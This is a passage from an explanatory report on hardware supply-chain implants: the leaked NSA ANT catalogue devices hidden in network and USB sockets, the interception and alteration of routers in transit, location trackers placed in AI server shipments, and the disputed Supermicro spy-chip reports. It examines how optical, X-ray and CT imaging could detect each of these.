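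In a desktop PC, expansion cards stand at right angles to the main board, so an X-ray taken through the main board shows them edge-on, with their chips overlapping. The inspector has to remove the card and lay it flat. A 2D X-ray would then reveal an extra chip under a heat sink or metal cover, and CT would be necessary only for a part inside the card's layers or inside another chip's package.

### The processor modules and the radio

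The NSA's more ambitious implants combined standard parts, with a "digital core" that did the computing and a radio board that connected it to the outside. All three cores in the catalogue have an ARM processor, memory and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA lets the same core handle different kinds of signals, including ones too fast for its processor.

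| | MAESTRO-II | TRINITY | JUNIORMINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | ARM7, 66 MHz | ARM9, 180 MHz | ARM9, 400 MHz |
| Flash memory | 4 MB | 4 MB | 32 MB |
| Working memory | 8 MB | 96 MB | 64 MB and 128 MB |
| FPGA | 500,000 gates | 1 million gates | 10,752 slices |
| Price | $3,000–4,000 | $625,000 for 100 | On request |
| Status | On the shelf | Special order | Planned for 2009 and 2010 |

TRINITY works out at $6,250 per unit. The transcription in Schneier on Security's *TRINITY* (2014) gives the same price and status. The memory sizes also match the part numbers on the NSA pages. TRINITY, for instance, uses three 32 MB memory chips, for a total of 96 MB.

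MAESTRO-II and TRINITY are multi-chip modules, in which several bare chips share one package. MAESTRO-II is about the size of a US dime (18 mm across), and TRINITY is smaller than a penny (19 mm). According to Schneier on Security's *JUNIORMINT* (2014), the newest core would come as a small circuit board for typical hiding places and as an "ultra-miniature" module for difficult ones. In the smaller version, the chips sit face down on tiny solder bumps, which saves the space that connecting wires would take up. The diagram labels part of the memory as a 3D stack.

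TRINITY contains at least six chips: a processor, an FPGA, a flash chip and three memory chips. In a good X-ray, they would appear as a cluster of rectangles with rows of fine connections around or beneath them. Stacked chips would overlap in a 2D X-ray taken from above and could look like one chip, but CT would separate them. An optical image would show only the outside of the package.

HOWLERMONKEY is the radio. Schneier on Security's *HOWLERMONKEY* (2014) lists it at $750 each for 40 units or $1,000 each for 25. The catalogue shows four versions at actual size. The one for FIREWALK is 16 by 16 mm, and the other three range from 30.5 by 6 mm to 50.8 by 11.5 mm.

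These implants are large for server board components. The FIREWALK version covers 256 square millimetres, 200 times the area of an 0603 part, so even a coarse image of the whole board would show it.

The search has to be fairly general, though. In 1984, inspectors found most of the Soviet implants after they knew which bar to X-ray. A picture of one HOWLERMONKEY is less useful because the designers rearranged the board to fit each hiding place, and its shape can vary greatly, according to the NSA page. Software that looked only for a 16 mm square would miss the long, narrow versions.

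The individual parts would not prove who built the implant either. Crypto Museum explains that ANT used mostly off-the-shelf components so that nobody could trace a discovered implant to the NSA. The chips would carry the markings of ordinary commercial manufacturers, and an X-ray of each would match a normal sample. Their combination and location would look suspicious, since very few legitimate designs need a processor, an FPGA and a radio inside a network socket.

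### Computers inside network and USB sockets

FIREWALK is the catalogue's best-hidden implant for a server board. It fits inside a stacked connector, a single metal-shelled part that combines a network socket with two USB sockets. It copies traffic from a network connection of up to one gigabit per second and sends selected data out by radio. Operators can also insert their own traffic, which lets them reach a network behind a firewall or one with no internet connection.

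The NSA lists FIREWALK at $537,000 for 50 units, or $10,740 each, with a prototype available in August 2008. At their listed prices, a TRINITY core and a HOWLERMONKEY radio together account for roughly two thirds of the unit price.

Crypto Museum's artist's impression shows the network and USB openings at the front of the housing, a board with power circuits standing directly behind them, and the implant at the back. Crypto Museum thinks the NSA probably replaced the connector's internal electronics in the supply chain or at the factory. This is a guess, because the FIREWALK page doesn't give the method of installation. Interception in transit is at least as likely, because the NSA used it for the three implants above and its staff photographed themselves altering intercepted network equipment.

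COTTONMOUTH-III, one of two related products that go into similar connectors, puts a TRINITY core, a HOWLERMONKEY radio and a USB hub into a stacked network and USB connector. It attacks through the computer's USB ports, and can load malicious software or pass data to another implant. Fifty units cost $1,248,000, or $24,960 each, and the NSA expected to have it by May 2009.

COTTONMOUTH-II cost only $4,000 per unit, but its connector hides just the USB hub and some switches. The core and a longer-range radio go elsewhere in the case, with wires between them. The design needed further work before anyone could use it.

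A good FIREWALK or COTTONMOUTH-III would look like the original socket from the outside, and an inspector who shone a light into the openings would see only the contacts. The solder on the underside of the board is more likely to reveal the swap. A connector of this type has more than 20 pins in plated holes, and someone who replaces it on a finished board has to melt all of those joints and make new ones. Careless work leaves flux residue, scorched resin or solder with a different shine from the neighbouring joints. An implant fitted at the factory would leave none of these signs. COTTONMOUTH-II should be much easier to spot because wires lead away from its socket.

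The metal shell stops light but is not much of an obstacle to X-rays. At an X-ray energy of 100 keV, μ is about 2.9 per centimetre for iron. Suppose that the beam crosses two steel walls, each 0.2 mm thick. The share that gets through is

exp(−2.9 × 0.04) = 0.89,

or 89%. A stacked connector has internal metal walls as well, but even eight such layers would let more than 60% through.

The electronics inside differ greatly in X-ray contrast. Silicon has a μ of about 0.43 per centimetre at the same energy, so a chip 0.3 mm thick removes only 1.3% of the beam. Tin, the main ingredient of modern solder, has a μ of about 12 per centimetre, and a solder ball 0.4 mm across removes nearly 40% of the rays through its centre. An inspector X-raying a suspect connector is therefore likely to notice a grid of solder balls before the chip above it.

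The bigger difficulty with 2D X-ray is overlap, because an image taken from above shows the network contacts, the USB contacts, the metal walls, the internal parts and the server board's copper on top of one another. An oblique view would separate them somewhat. Comparing the image with one of a known-good connector of the same make would also help, since a processor module and a radio board would change much of the image.

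CT would separate these layers, and the inspector needs to scan only a small region. Even for a connector at the board's edge, however, some scan angles send the X-rays edgeways through the board, the same problem that makes CT of a whole board difficult. An inspector with strong suspicions can unsolder the connector and scan it alone, which gives a clearer image but means reworking the board.

LevelBlue suggests looking for the USB implants without imaging, by checking the computer's list of USB devices. A hidden hub or malicious device may appear there because it will probably identify itself to the computer. This check would not expose FIREWALK, which works on the network side. LevelBlue presents it as a thought experiment, not as something anyone has tried on a real implant.

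Weighing might help to decide which connectors to scan. A reader of Schneier on Security recalled that British investigators once looked for altered card terminals by weighing them and opening only the heavy ones. A few extra grams would be hard to detect in a complete server, where cables, screws and approved substitute parts also vary in weight. The method would work better on connectors already removed, but by then an X-ray would take little extra effort and show much more.

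### Ordinary Ethernet jacks in a CT scan

An inspector needs to know what belongs in a network socket before calling anything suspicious. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer who helped design the open-source Novena laptop, published a useful example in Bunnie Studios' *Novena in the X-Ray*. He took the main board out of his own laptop and scanned it in a CT scanner that Nadya Peek of MIT gave him access to. He showed the Ethernet jacks because they are closed metal boxes, and he named FIREWALK as an example of what an attacker could put in one.

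The scan showed the expected array of ferrite cores. Ferrite is a dense magnetic ceramic, and each core is wound with fine copper wire to form a transformer. Gigabit Ethernet sends data over four pairs of wires, and the transformers pass the signals while electrically isolating the computer from the cable. Wood thinks someone mistook normal parts like these for an implant in another network socket.

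Transformer cores are thick, rounded pieces of ceramic wound with wire, whereas the chips in a computer module are flat and have regular rows of connections. An altered jack has to keep the network connection working, so it still needs transformers or something that does the same job. CT might therefore show the usual cores squeezed into less space beside a flat board, or an unfamiliar arrangement in their place.

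However, Crypto Museum notes that some ordinary sockets contain an Ethernet chip as well as the transformers, so a chip in the jack is not proof of an implant. An inspector who finds one has to check whether the manufacturer offers that version of the connector and whether this server should have it. A network chip alone would be plausible, but six chips in one module with a separate radio board would be very hard to explain.

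Judging by the figures for thin steel above, Huang probably didn't need a massive X-ray dose to get through the jack's shielding, as one reader of Bunnie Studios guessed he had. The same reader made a better point about the board's copper traces, which they had expected to stand out more clearly. A scan can show large ferrite cores well and still be too faint for following fine wiring.

Dense metal can also distort a CT scan. iFixit's *Analyzing PCB Structures in CT Scans* shows cloudy patches around steel motor parts and around the magnets in a pair of smart glasses. iFixit treats these patches as a helpful sign of a change in density, which is reasonable when exploring a gadget, but they could hide a thin silicon chip next to a steel wall.

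Huang's scan is a reference for one model of clean jack, but it did not test whether CT finds implants because the board had none. He also had the advantage of knowing the design. A server owner could get a similar reference by scanning several identical connectors from different suppliers, in case an attacker had altered a whole shipment.

### How many the NSA used, and what came later

The catalogue does not record individual operations, so readers cannot work out from it how many of these implants reached a target. Its status lines give a few hints. NSA marks GINSU as "Released / Deployed", which implies that BULLDOZER was in use somewhere. IRONCHEF was ready for immediate delivery, which is weaker evidence of use. FIREWALK was still a prototype, and COTTONMOUTH-III was nine months from its expected delivery date.

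According to the catalogue, the NSA had "widely deployed" JETPLOW, a firmware implant for Cisco firewalls, and had put another, FEEDTROUGH, on many Juniper firewalls. None of the pages for hardware implants has a comparable statement. This is modest evidence that the agency used firmware implants more often than hardware ones, which would make sense because firmware cost nothing per copy and operators could install some of it over the internet.

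The prices also suggest selective use. At $10,740 each, FIREWALK implants for 1,000 servers would cost about $10.7 million, excluding installation. The NSA sold its connector implants in lots of 50 and its radio in lots of 25 or 40, which suits operations against chosen targets better than altering a whole production run. Random checks could easily miss so few altered machines.

The catalogue dates from 2008, so its entries are now very old. When it leaked, Dark Reading's *NSA Elite Hacking Team Operations Exposed* already noted that its age left open what else the agency had. Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* quotes Der Spiegel's view that ANT was constantly improving its tools, since the catalogue's pages often mention plans for a future release.

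WAGONBED and FLUXBABBITT were made for particular HP and Dell servers that have long been obsolete, so an inspector is unlikely to find those exact versions. FIREWALK is less dated because it was designed for one-gigabit Ethernet. The fast links between modern AI servers use different connectors, but many servers still have a one-gigabit Ethernet socket for the management controller. An implant there would have access to the traffic of administrators who control the machine.

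JUNIORMINT had more than twice the processor clock speed of TRINITY, eight times the flash memory and twice the working memory. The NSA planned to have JUNIORMINT's smallest version by June 2010. No later catalogue has leaked, so nobody outside the agency can check whether that version worked or what followed it. Commercial chips have shrunk considerably since then, and a modern implant with the same abilities could be smaller than the 16 mm radio board alone.

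## Routers and AI servers altered in transit

The catalogue lists devices that NSA staff could fit into intercepted equipment. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter by the head of the Access and Target Development department, describes the interception itself. It became public in May 2014 with Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide*. Many readers thought its two photographs showed a hardware implant being installed in a router, but they may show something else.

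According to the author, the NSA intercepts servers, routers and other network devices on their way to its targets and diverts them to a secret location. Staff of Tailored Access Operations install "beacon implants" there, repackage the devices and send them on. The author counts these operations among the unit's most productive because they place an access point inside a network that is otherwise hard to enter.

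The first photograph shows people opening a carton with Cisco's name and logo on the side. According to the caption, staff open intercepted packages carefully. The second shows what the caption calls a "load station", which "implants a beacon". The carton is the only link to Cisco, since the text never mentions the company.

Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, notes that Der Spiegel published a fuller copy in January of that year, which names a target. The NSA had altered devices bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for use in its internet backbone. After several months, a beacon in one device contacted the NSA's covert servers, and operators used the connection to break further into the device and survey the network. They found that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. The NSA had never had access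 to the mobile network before, and it was soon automatically collecting call records that included subscribers' locations.

This is much better evidence of use than most of the catalogue offers, because the author describes an altered device that reached its target and worked. The author doesn't give the make of the device or explain the nature of the beacon.

### Hardware implant or altered firmware?

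Journalists filled the gap with different descriptions of what the NSA installed. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* says the agency loaded shipments with physical spyware. TechRadar's *Photos reveal NSA tampered with Cisco router prior to export* describes staff installing a kind of "Trojan horse" in the hardware, and Business Insider's *Photos Of The NSA's Secret Workshop Where It Intercepts Packages* describes them planting bugs. Zeus News, an Italian technology site, instead reports that they installed "beacon firmware" using a load station designed for the task. All four accounts draw on the same article and photographs, so the number supporting each version doesn't show which is correct.

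The NSA used the word "implant" for code as well as for devices, so the word alone doesn't establish that a router had hardware added. JETPLOW, an implant for Cisco firewalls in the NSA's catalogue, was firmware.

The router beacons seem more likely to have been firmware than added hardware. A beacon only has to contact its operators occasionally and wait for instructions. A router is already a networked computer, so a small piece of code can do this without any added parts. "Load" is also the usual word for installing software. In the Syrian case, the operators used the beacon's call to do more to the device remotely, which is consistent with the beacon being a small initial foothold.

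None of this rules out hardware implants. The NSA also used interdiction to install WAGONBED, a hardware implant that worked with code in the server's BIOS, and the newsletter covers servers as well as routers. A load station could in principle have installed both hardware and code. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, first published three days after the book, concluded that the material contained no information about specific products or how the implants worked, which is still a fair summary.

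### What altered firmware leaves behind

If the beacon was only firmware, no image of the router's circuit board would have revealed it. Flash memory stores each bit as electric charge trapped in a transistor, so rewriting the chip only moves electrons into or out of transistors that are already there.

Electrons do have mass, but far too little to matter. Suppose that an attacker changes every bit in a 16 MB flash chip, and that each change moves 10,000 electrons. The chip has about 134 million bits, so the total change in mass is at most

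134,000,000 × 10,000 × 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ g ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ g,

or about a millionth of a billionth of a gram. The board absorbs X-rays just as it did before, so neither a 2D X-ray nor CT can find the change, however sharp the image.

Any physical traces come from handling. If the staff loaded the code through one of the router's ordinary ports, they didn't have to open the case, and only the packaging would show signs of their work. If they had to reach the flash chip, they would have removed screws and perhaps broken a label across the seam of the case. Replacing the chip would disturb its solder, unless it sat in a socket. An optical inspection could detect scratched screw heads, a lifted label or fresh solder, but a legitimate repair can leave the same marks.

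An intact seal is weak evidence that nobody opened the box. Security Affairs' *NSA intercepts US-made Routers to implant surveillance backdoor* quotes Greenwald as writing that the NSA repackages devices "with a factory seal". Only Greenwald mentions the seal; the newsletter mentions just the repackaging. Still, an agency that can build a radio into a network socket can presumably obtain the printed tape to reseal a box.

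A seal that is different on every unit is harder to replace. One of Schneier's readers suggested that the manufacturer photograph each sealed device before it leaves the factory, so that the customer can compare the seal on arrival. A Techdirt reader proposed covering the screws with glittery nail varnish and photographing the pattern before shipping and on arrival. The flecks settle at random, so a forger would have to reproduce their exact positions. The NSA made the same kind of comparison with the machines it sent to Moscow in 1984, using each unit as its own reference. The photographs are useful only if they reach the customer by a route that the interceptor can't tamper with.

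Broken seals are also common for reasons unrelated to implants. *Criminal Complaint* (2025), by the US Commerce Department agent Tyler Fox, describes AI hardware that investigators found in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025. Someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes and added labels that described the contents as adapters. According to Fox, alleged smugglers did this to hide Nvidia products from export inspectors. A later buyer would have seen real signs of tampering on the boxes, but could not have told from them whether anyone had altered the boards.

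To find altered firmware, an inspector has to compare the flash chip's contents with a known-good copy, and should read the chip with separate equipment. Running the router's own check is easier but less reliable, because altered firmware can return the expected result.

Cisco advised hardening network equipment and monitoring traffic. For the hardening, it linked to a paper on checking the integrity of router software. For the monitoring, it suggested recording which addresses each part of the network communicates with, reviewing logs for unexpected logins and commands, and adding instruments to oversee the network devices. Monitoring can detect a beacon that imaging cannot, because the beacon has to transmit eventually. But the Syrian beacon transmitted only after several months, so a one- or two-week test before installation could easily have missed it. The monitoring should also run on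 separate equipment, since an altered router could omit its own messages from its logs.

### Cisco's complaint and decoy addresses

Cisco denied any part in the interceptions. Its general counsel, Mark Chandler, wrote that the company does not work with any government to weaken its products. Its chief executive, John Chambers, asked for "new standards of conduct" for the NSA in a letter to President Obama dated 15 May 2014. According to Techdirt, Chambers wrote that Cisco could not operate this way because customers relied on it to deliver products of the highest integrity to their doorsteps.

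By March 2015 the company was offering to ship equipment to fake addresses. Under the procedure in the newsletter, the NSA picks out shipments by their destination, so if the label shows an unrelated address, the interceptor has to find out some other way that the box is going to a target.

Schneier's readers pointed out that a decoy address does not help if the interceptor can read the manufacturer's order records, or if someone alters the equipment before it leaves the factory. An unusual address could also draw attention to a large order. The NSA would have to do far more work to intercept everything within 300 miles of a target, as one reader suggested it could. Staff opened these packages by hand, and altering hundreds of routers to reach one would also leave many more devices for somebody to examine. Neither Cisco nor anyone else has published evidence of whether the decoys worked.

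### Location trackers in AI servers

US authorities have since intercepted computer equipment for a different purpose. Reuters reported on 13 August 2025 that they had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought might end up in China, where US export rules restrict sales. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) carries the full report. Two anonymous sources with direct knowledge described the practice, and five more in the AI server supply chain said they were aware of it.

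The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the shipping boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another person, who had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers, said the larger ones were about the size of a smartphone. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) adds that others were much smaller and that investigators sometimes used the two sizes together. Finding a large tracker might lead a smuggler to stop looking for smaller ones, although the sources do not give that as the reason for using both.

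The people who found the trackers had the most to lose from them. Two resellers of restricted chips in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for trackers. An affidavit in a US case against two Chinese nationals, also from August 2025, quotes a message telling one of them to check a batch of Quanta servers: "you must look for it carefully". None of these accounts mentions X-rays, and unpacking the server and looking would usually be enough to find a tracker the size of a phone. The finds don't show how many smaller trackers the resellers missed.

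Fox's affidavit gives an idea of how closely this trade inspects its goods. The agents had moved the hardware from the New Jersey warehouse into government custody, but the alleged smugglers believed that an undercover agent had stolen it. They offered $1 million for its return, provided they could inspect it first. Six people came, opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory with photographs of the labels and boards. The inventory listed 179 items, including 91 baseboards that each hold eight Nvidia H200 processors. The inspectors were confirming that the goods were there, and the affidavit mentions no tracker, but anyone who opens every box has a good chance of finding a large one.

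Agencies and companies said little about the trackers. According to the sources, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, is typically involved. The department did not respond to Reuters, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI declined to comment. Dell said it was "not aware" of a government initiative to place trackers in its shipments, while Super Micro would not discuss its security practices. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) reports Nvidia's statement that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. This is compatible with the Reuters report, because its sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where along the route.

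This method has been used since at least 1985. According to a court decision Reuters found, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from a Hughes Aircraft shipment at a Houston airport that year and installed a tracker. Agents sometimes need only administrative approval, though a warrant makes the results easier to use as evidence. The manufacturer may consent to the tracking or may never find out about it.

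By 2026, the policy debate had moved from hidden trackers to having chips report where they are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about a study of the options. By one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, far more than investigators could follow with devices they place by hand. CSET found that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The proposed Chip Security Act would require chips to have some form of location verification.

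In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the authenticated reply. If the reply takes a time t, the chip can be no further away than

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Any hidden tracker that relies on GPS has the same two weaknesses once the server reaches its destination.

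Another limit of a tracker in the packaging is that it reports only the packaging's location. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice accused three people of staging dummy servers to mislead inspectors while the real ones went to China. Trackers left on the original boxes would not have exposed such a substitution. A tracker inside the server would have been more useful to investigators, which may be why some were installed there despite the greater effort.

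### Trackers and board implants in an image

A tracker hidden in a server is only loosely a hardware implant. It secretly reveals the server's location, but it doesn't have to be connected to the server's circuits, and without a connection it can't read data or change firmware the way an implant wired into the board can.

The tracker is much easier to find because it works independently of the server. It needs an antenna, a radio and, because a crated server has no power, its own battery. Suppose each position report draws 100 milliamps for 30 seconds, or about 0.83 milliamp-hours. Reporting every hour for 60 days then takes 1,200 milliamp-hours, which requires a battery like those in small phones. A 220 milliamp-hour coin cell could power about four reports a day over the same period. Smaller trackers therefore have to report less often or stop sooner. A board implant can draw power from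 the server and needs no battery, but it works only when the server has power.

A smartphone-sized tracker, about 150 by 70 mm, covers some 8,000 times the area of an 0603 part. A quick photograph of the server's interior with the lid off would show it, unless it was under a cover or inside another component. But an inspector who photographs only the main board could miss it, because it may be stuck to the case or buried in the foam.

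X-rays of the packaging would show a tracker clearly. At 100 keV, 5 cm of packing foam absorbs only about 3% of the beam, while a lithium battery 4 mm thick absorbs roughly a fifth. The metal on the tracker's circuit board would stand out too. The server itself is harder to see through. One centimetre of solid copper lets less than 2% of the beam through at this energy. A tracker behind a large heat sink might therefore not appear in an X-ray of the whole machine, and opening the case would be quicker than finding a stronger X-ray source.

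| Alteration | Optical image | 2D X-ray | CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | Nothing on the board; perhaps signs of handling | No change | No change |
| Tracker in the packaging | Visible when someone takes the packing apart | Battery and circuits stand out against foam | Rarely needed |
| Tracker inside the case | Usually visible with the lid off | Battery and circuits, unless thick metal is in the way | Useful if it is inside another part |
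| Implant wired into the board | An extra part or wire, unless disguised or covered | Extra metal and solder, if other parts do not hide them | The implant's depth and its connections |

Most server boards have a coin cell to keep the clock running, so a battery alone doesn't prove that someone has added a tracker. But the coin cell is in a known place, and a second battery taped to the inside of the case is much harder to explain.

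A tracker's presence also doesn't show who installed it. Cisco lists real-time transport tracking among its ordinary supply-chain protections. *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reports that thieves fake GPS signals when they steal such equipment, which suggests that the owners or carriers were tracking it. A tracker that a buyer finds may therefore be a freight company's precaution against theft, and its serial number or SIM card is more likely than an X-ray to identify its owner.

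## The disputed reports of added chips on Supermicro boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a unit of China's People's Liberation Army had got tiny chips onto server boards sold by Supermicro, a Californian company that used contractors in China to make the boards. If true, this would be a case of seeding. The companies that Bloomberg named denied the story, and Bloomberg has stood by it. Nobody has published a photograph, an X-ray or a specimen of the chips, whereas resellers in China photographed the trackers they removed from servers.

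### The 2018 report and its sources

*China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018) summarises the allegations. In 2015, security testers examining servers from Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy, found a chip that did not belong there. Apple reportedly found similar chips the same year, and Amazon found altered boards in its Chinese data centres. Defense Department data centres and CIA drone operations also used Supermicro servers. Bloomberg wrote that a secret US investigation was still open three years later.

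*The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (D'Antoine, 2022) collects the magazine's descriptions of the chip. The magazine reported that it was grey or off-white, "not much bigger than a grain of rice", and looked like a signal conditioning coupler, a small part that few people would take for a microchip. It also reported that the chip was connected to the management controller, through which it could alter the server's operating system, and that in one case the chips were thin enough to fit between the board's fibreglass layers.

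The China Project's *Did China successfully hack hardware at the CIA, Apple, Amazon* quotes a different size, "as small as a sharpened pencil tip". A grain of rice is about 6 mm long and a pencil tip is less than 1 mm across, so an inspector could not search for just one size. Mehta and colleagues add that the chips reportedly varied, which investigators took as a sign that the attackers had supplied different chips to different factories.

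Bloomberg had 17 anonymous sources, including six current and former senior national security officials, two people at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and three Apple insiders. Individual claims had fewer sources. The security researcher Trammell Hudson quotes some of the attributions in *Modchips of the State*, the annotated text of a talk:

| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| Testers found a tiny chip that was not in the board's design | One person familiar with the process |
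| Some chips were between the board's layers | One person who had seen pictures |
| Chinese military operatives inserted the chips during manufacturing | Two officials |
| The attack affected almost 30 companies | One official |
| Apple found chips in the summer of 2015 | Three senior Apple insiders |

The total of 17 is therefore a poor measure of how many people knew what the chips looked like. The claim about the buried chip, which would be the hardest to find, relies on one person's memory of some pictures.

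### The denials and Bloomberg's reply

Apple (2018) wrote that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. Bloomberg had linked 7,000 Supermicro servers to Topsy, a company Apple owned, but Apple put the number at about 2,000. Its best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab. Gizmodo Australia quotes a senior engineer involved in Apple's internal investigation, who complained that nobody had given the company a chip, a board or even an email to examine.

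AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* also denies that the company ever found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards in any Elemental or Amazon system. emptywheel's *Rattled* reproduces an Amazon statement that staff had re-reviewed the outside security audit done before Amazon bought Elemental. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Andy Jassy of AWS both called for a retraction. ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions* includes Jassy's post.

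Government statements were more guarded. The Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same position. Supermicro (2021) lists several others. Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said he had seen no evidence of tampering, and the NSA said it was "befuddled" and could not corroborate the report. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, warned officials to be careful what they read, without confirming or denying the report. Officials might well say such things to protect a secret investigation. Apple's denial is harder to explain this way because it is so specific and because a listed company can get into serious trouble for misleading its shareholders.

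In *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*, Fleishman (2018) reports Bloomberg's reply that its reporters had worked on the story for more than a year and conducted over 100 interviews, and that 17 people had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". Bloomberg had also published the companies' full statements and one from China's foreign ministry. Fleishman notes that none of the parties accused Bloomberg of making anything up.

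There was also some reason to expect officials to stay silent. Krebs on Security (2018) reports that the US government has long had an unofficial list of components and vendors that its buyers must avoid, so officials can evidently distrust a supplier for years without saying so publicly.

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer and one of the few people Bloomberg named, had explained to a reporter how hardware implants work in theory. He later said that the published account matched his hypothetical examples suspiciously well. On his own site, Securing Hardware, he was still confident that there was "some truth" to the story, but suspected that details had changed as people without hardware expertise passed them on. If he is right, something did happen, but the published description of the chip may come partly from his examples.

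### The 2021 report

Bloomberg followed up with a longer history on 12 February 2021. Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) quotes its central claim, from 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials, that Supermicro's products had been under federal scrutiny for much of the past decade. Around 2012, the FBI began using warrants to monitor the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers. According to the data-centre publication DCD, Bloomberg did not accuse the company itself of wrongdoing. The theory was that Chinese agents had infiltrated Supermicro or one of its manufacturers without the company's knowledge, and that US officials had left some altered servers running to avoid revealing what they knew.

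More of the sources gave their names this time. Mike Quinn, a security executive who had worked at Cisco and Microsoft, said US Air Force officials had briefed him about added chips on Supermicro boards. He said "it was architected onto the final device", not soldered on by someone in a hotel room. Wccftech reports that Quinn's employer was a potential bidder for Air Force contracts and that the officials wanted to keep Supermicro equipment out of any work it did for them.

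Quinn's account is the best public evidence for Bloomberg's version, because a named person with relevant experience described a specific warning with a practical purpose. But he described a briefing, not a board he had examined. Matt Tait, a cybersecurity fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, thought a source had misunderstood a general FBI briefing about Chinese supply-chain activity. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, quotes Tait's further objection that a story this big, with denials this blunt, needed better than "third- and fourth-hand sourcing".

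Part of the new report concerned hidden code rather than added chips. PC Perspective's *Announcing The Supermicro Spy Chip Sequel* (2021) describes an allegation that the Chinese government had hidden code in the spare memory of the boards' BIOS chips. DCD mentions "secret chips" that sent data from thousands of Defense Department servers to China in 2010, which seems to be a garbled version of the same allegation. If so, the alleged implant was in firmware, and no image of those boards would have revealed it.

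Supermicro called the report "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". The NSA told Bloomberg that it stood by its 2018 comments and could not confirm that the newly alleged incident ever occurred.

### The audit and the missing specimen

Soon after the first report, Supermicro commissioned an investigation by an outside firm, which DCD identifies as Nardello & Co. On 11 December 2018, Supermicro (2018) announced that the investigators had found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board in Bloomberg's illustration, boards that the companies in the article had bought, and more recent ones.

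The choice of boards was sensible, but the announcement doesn't give the number of boards or the imaging methods, so outsiders can't tell how much the result rules out. If 1% of the relevant boards had an added chip, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 300 boards. The investigators would also have had to recognise the chip when they saw it.

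The lack of a specimen is stronger evidence against Bloomberg's account, and it has grown stronger with time. A reader of the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper expected altered boards to turn up on eBay. Another reader, who runs a large computing cluster, replied that such servers normally stay in use for three to five years. Boards from 2015 should therefore have been on the second-hand market by about 2020, and any researcher could have bought one. Hackett asked in 2021 why no chip had appeared in public.

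But few second-hand buyers examine boards closely, and the government may have collected the altered ones. FitzPatrick also points out, in Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, that nobody had published identifying details that owners could check for. Supermicro's customers therefore never knew what to look for, as the typewriter inspectors did after their first find.

### The part in Bloomberg's pictures

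The hardware security researcher Theodore Markettos had no specimen to study, so he examined Bloomberg's pictures in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*. One picture shows a part with six terminals in a ceramic package of roughly 1 by 2 mm, a type common for passive components. Markettos used frames from an animation to identify the board as a Supermicro B1DRi. The highlighted part sits on an empty footprint between the management controller and what is probably its flash chip.

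The flash bus is a good place for an implant. Markettos calculated that six terminals would be enough for its four wires plus power and ground. The controller's firmware didn't appear to have strong protection against changes, so a small alteration on the bus might make the controller fetch more code over the network. Readers asked why an attacker wouldn't put malicious firmware in the flash chip instead. One answer was that many buyers update the firmware, which would wipe the malicious code but leave an implant in place.

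Markettos concluded that the story "seems to pass the sniff test", but stressed that there were few facts and much supposition. One reader objected that this conclusion covered only the technical part, and that for the whole story to be true, Apple, Amazon and several government agencies also had to be wrong or lying.

The pictures may not show a real implant. Markettos allowed that the animation could be an artist's concept, Hudson describes it as one, and FitzPatrick writes that the device and its position were only representative. Hudson took the position as a sign of good technical review because he would have chosen the same spot. FitzPatrick would have chosen it too, but he had once discussed with someone how he would place an implant. The illustration may reflect that kind of expert advice, in which case its accuracy is not independent evidence of an attack.

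The pictured part may itself be ordinary. A reader of Light Blue Touchpaper thought it looked like a commercial balun, a component for radio circuits, and that the square Markettos took for a silicon chip was a mark showing which way round to fit it. ServeTheHome, a server-review site, also suspected that the picture was a stock image. It doubted that a part so small could contain the memory, processor and networking that Bloomberg's caption described. A simpler device that only altered data on the flash bus would need much less, and Hudson has built a working one that is somewhat larger than the pictured part.

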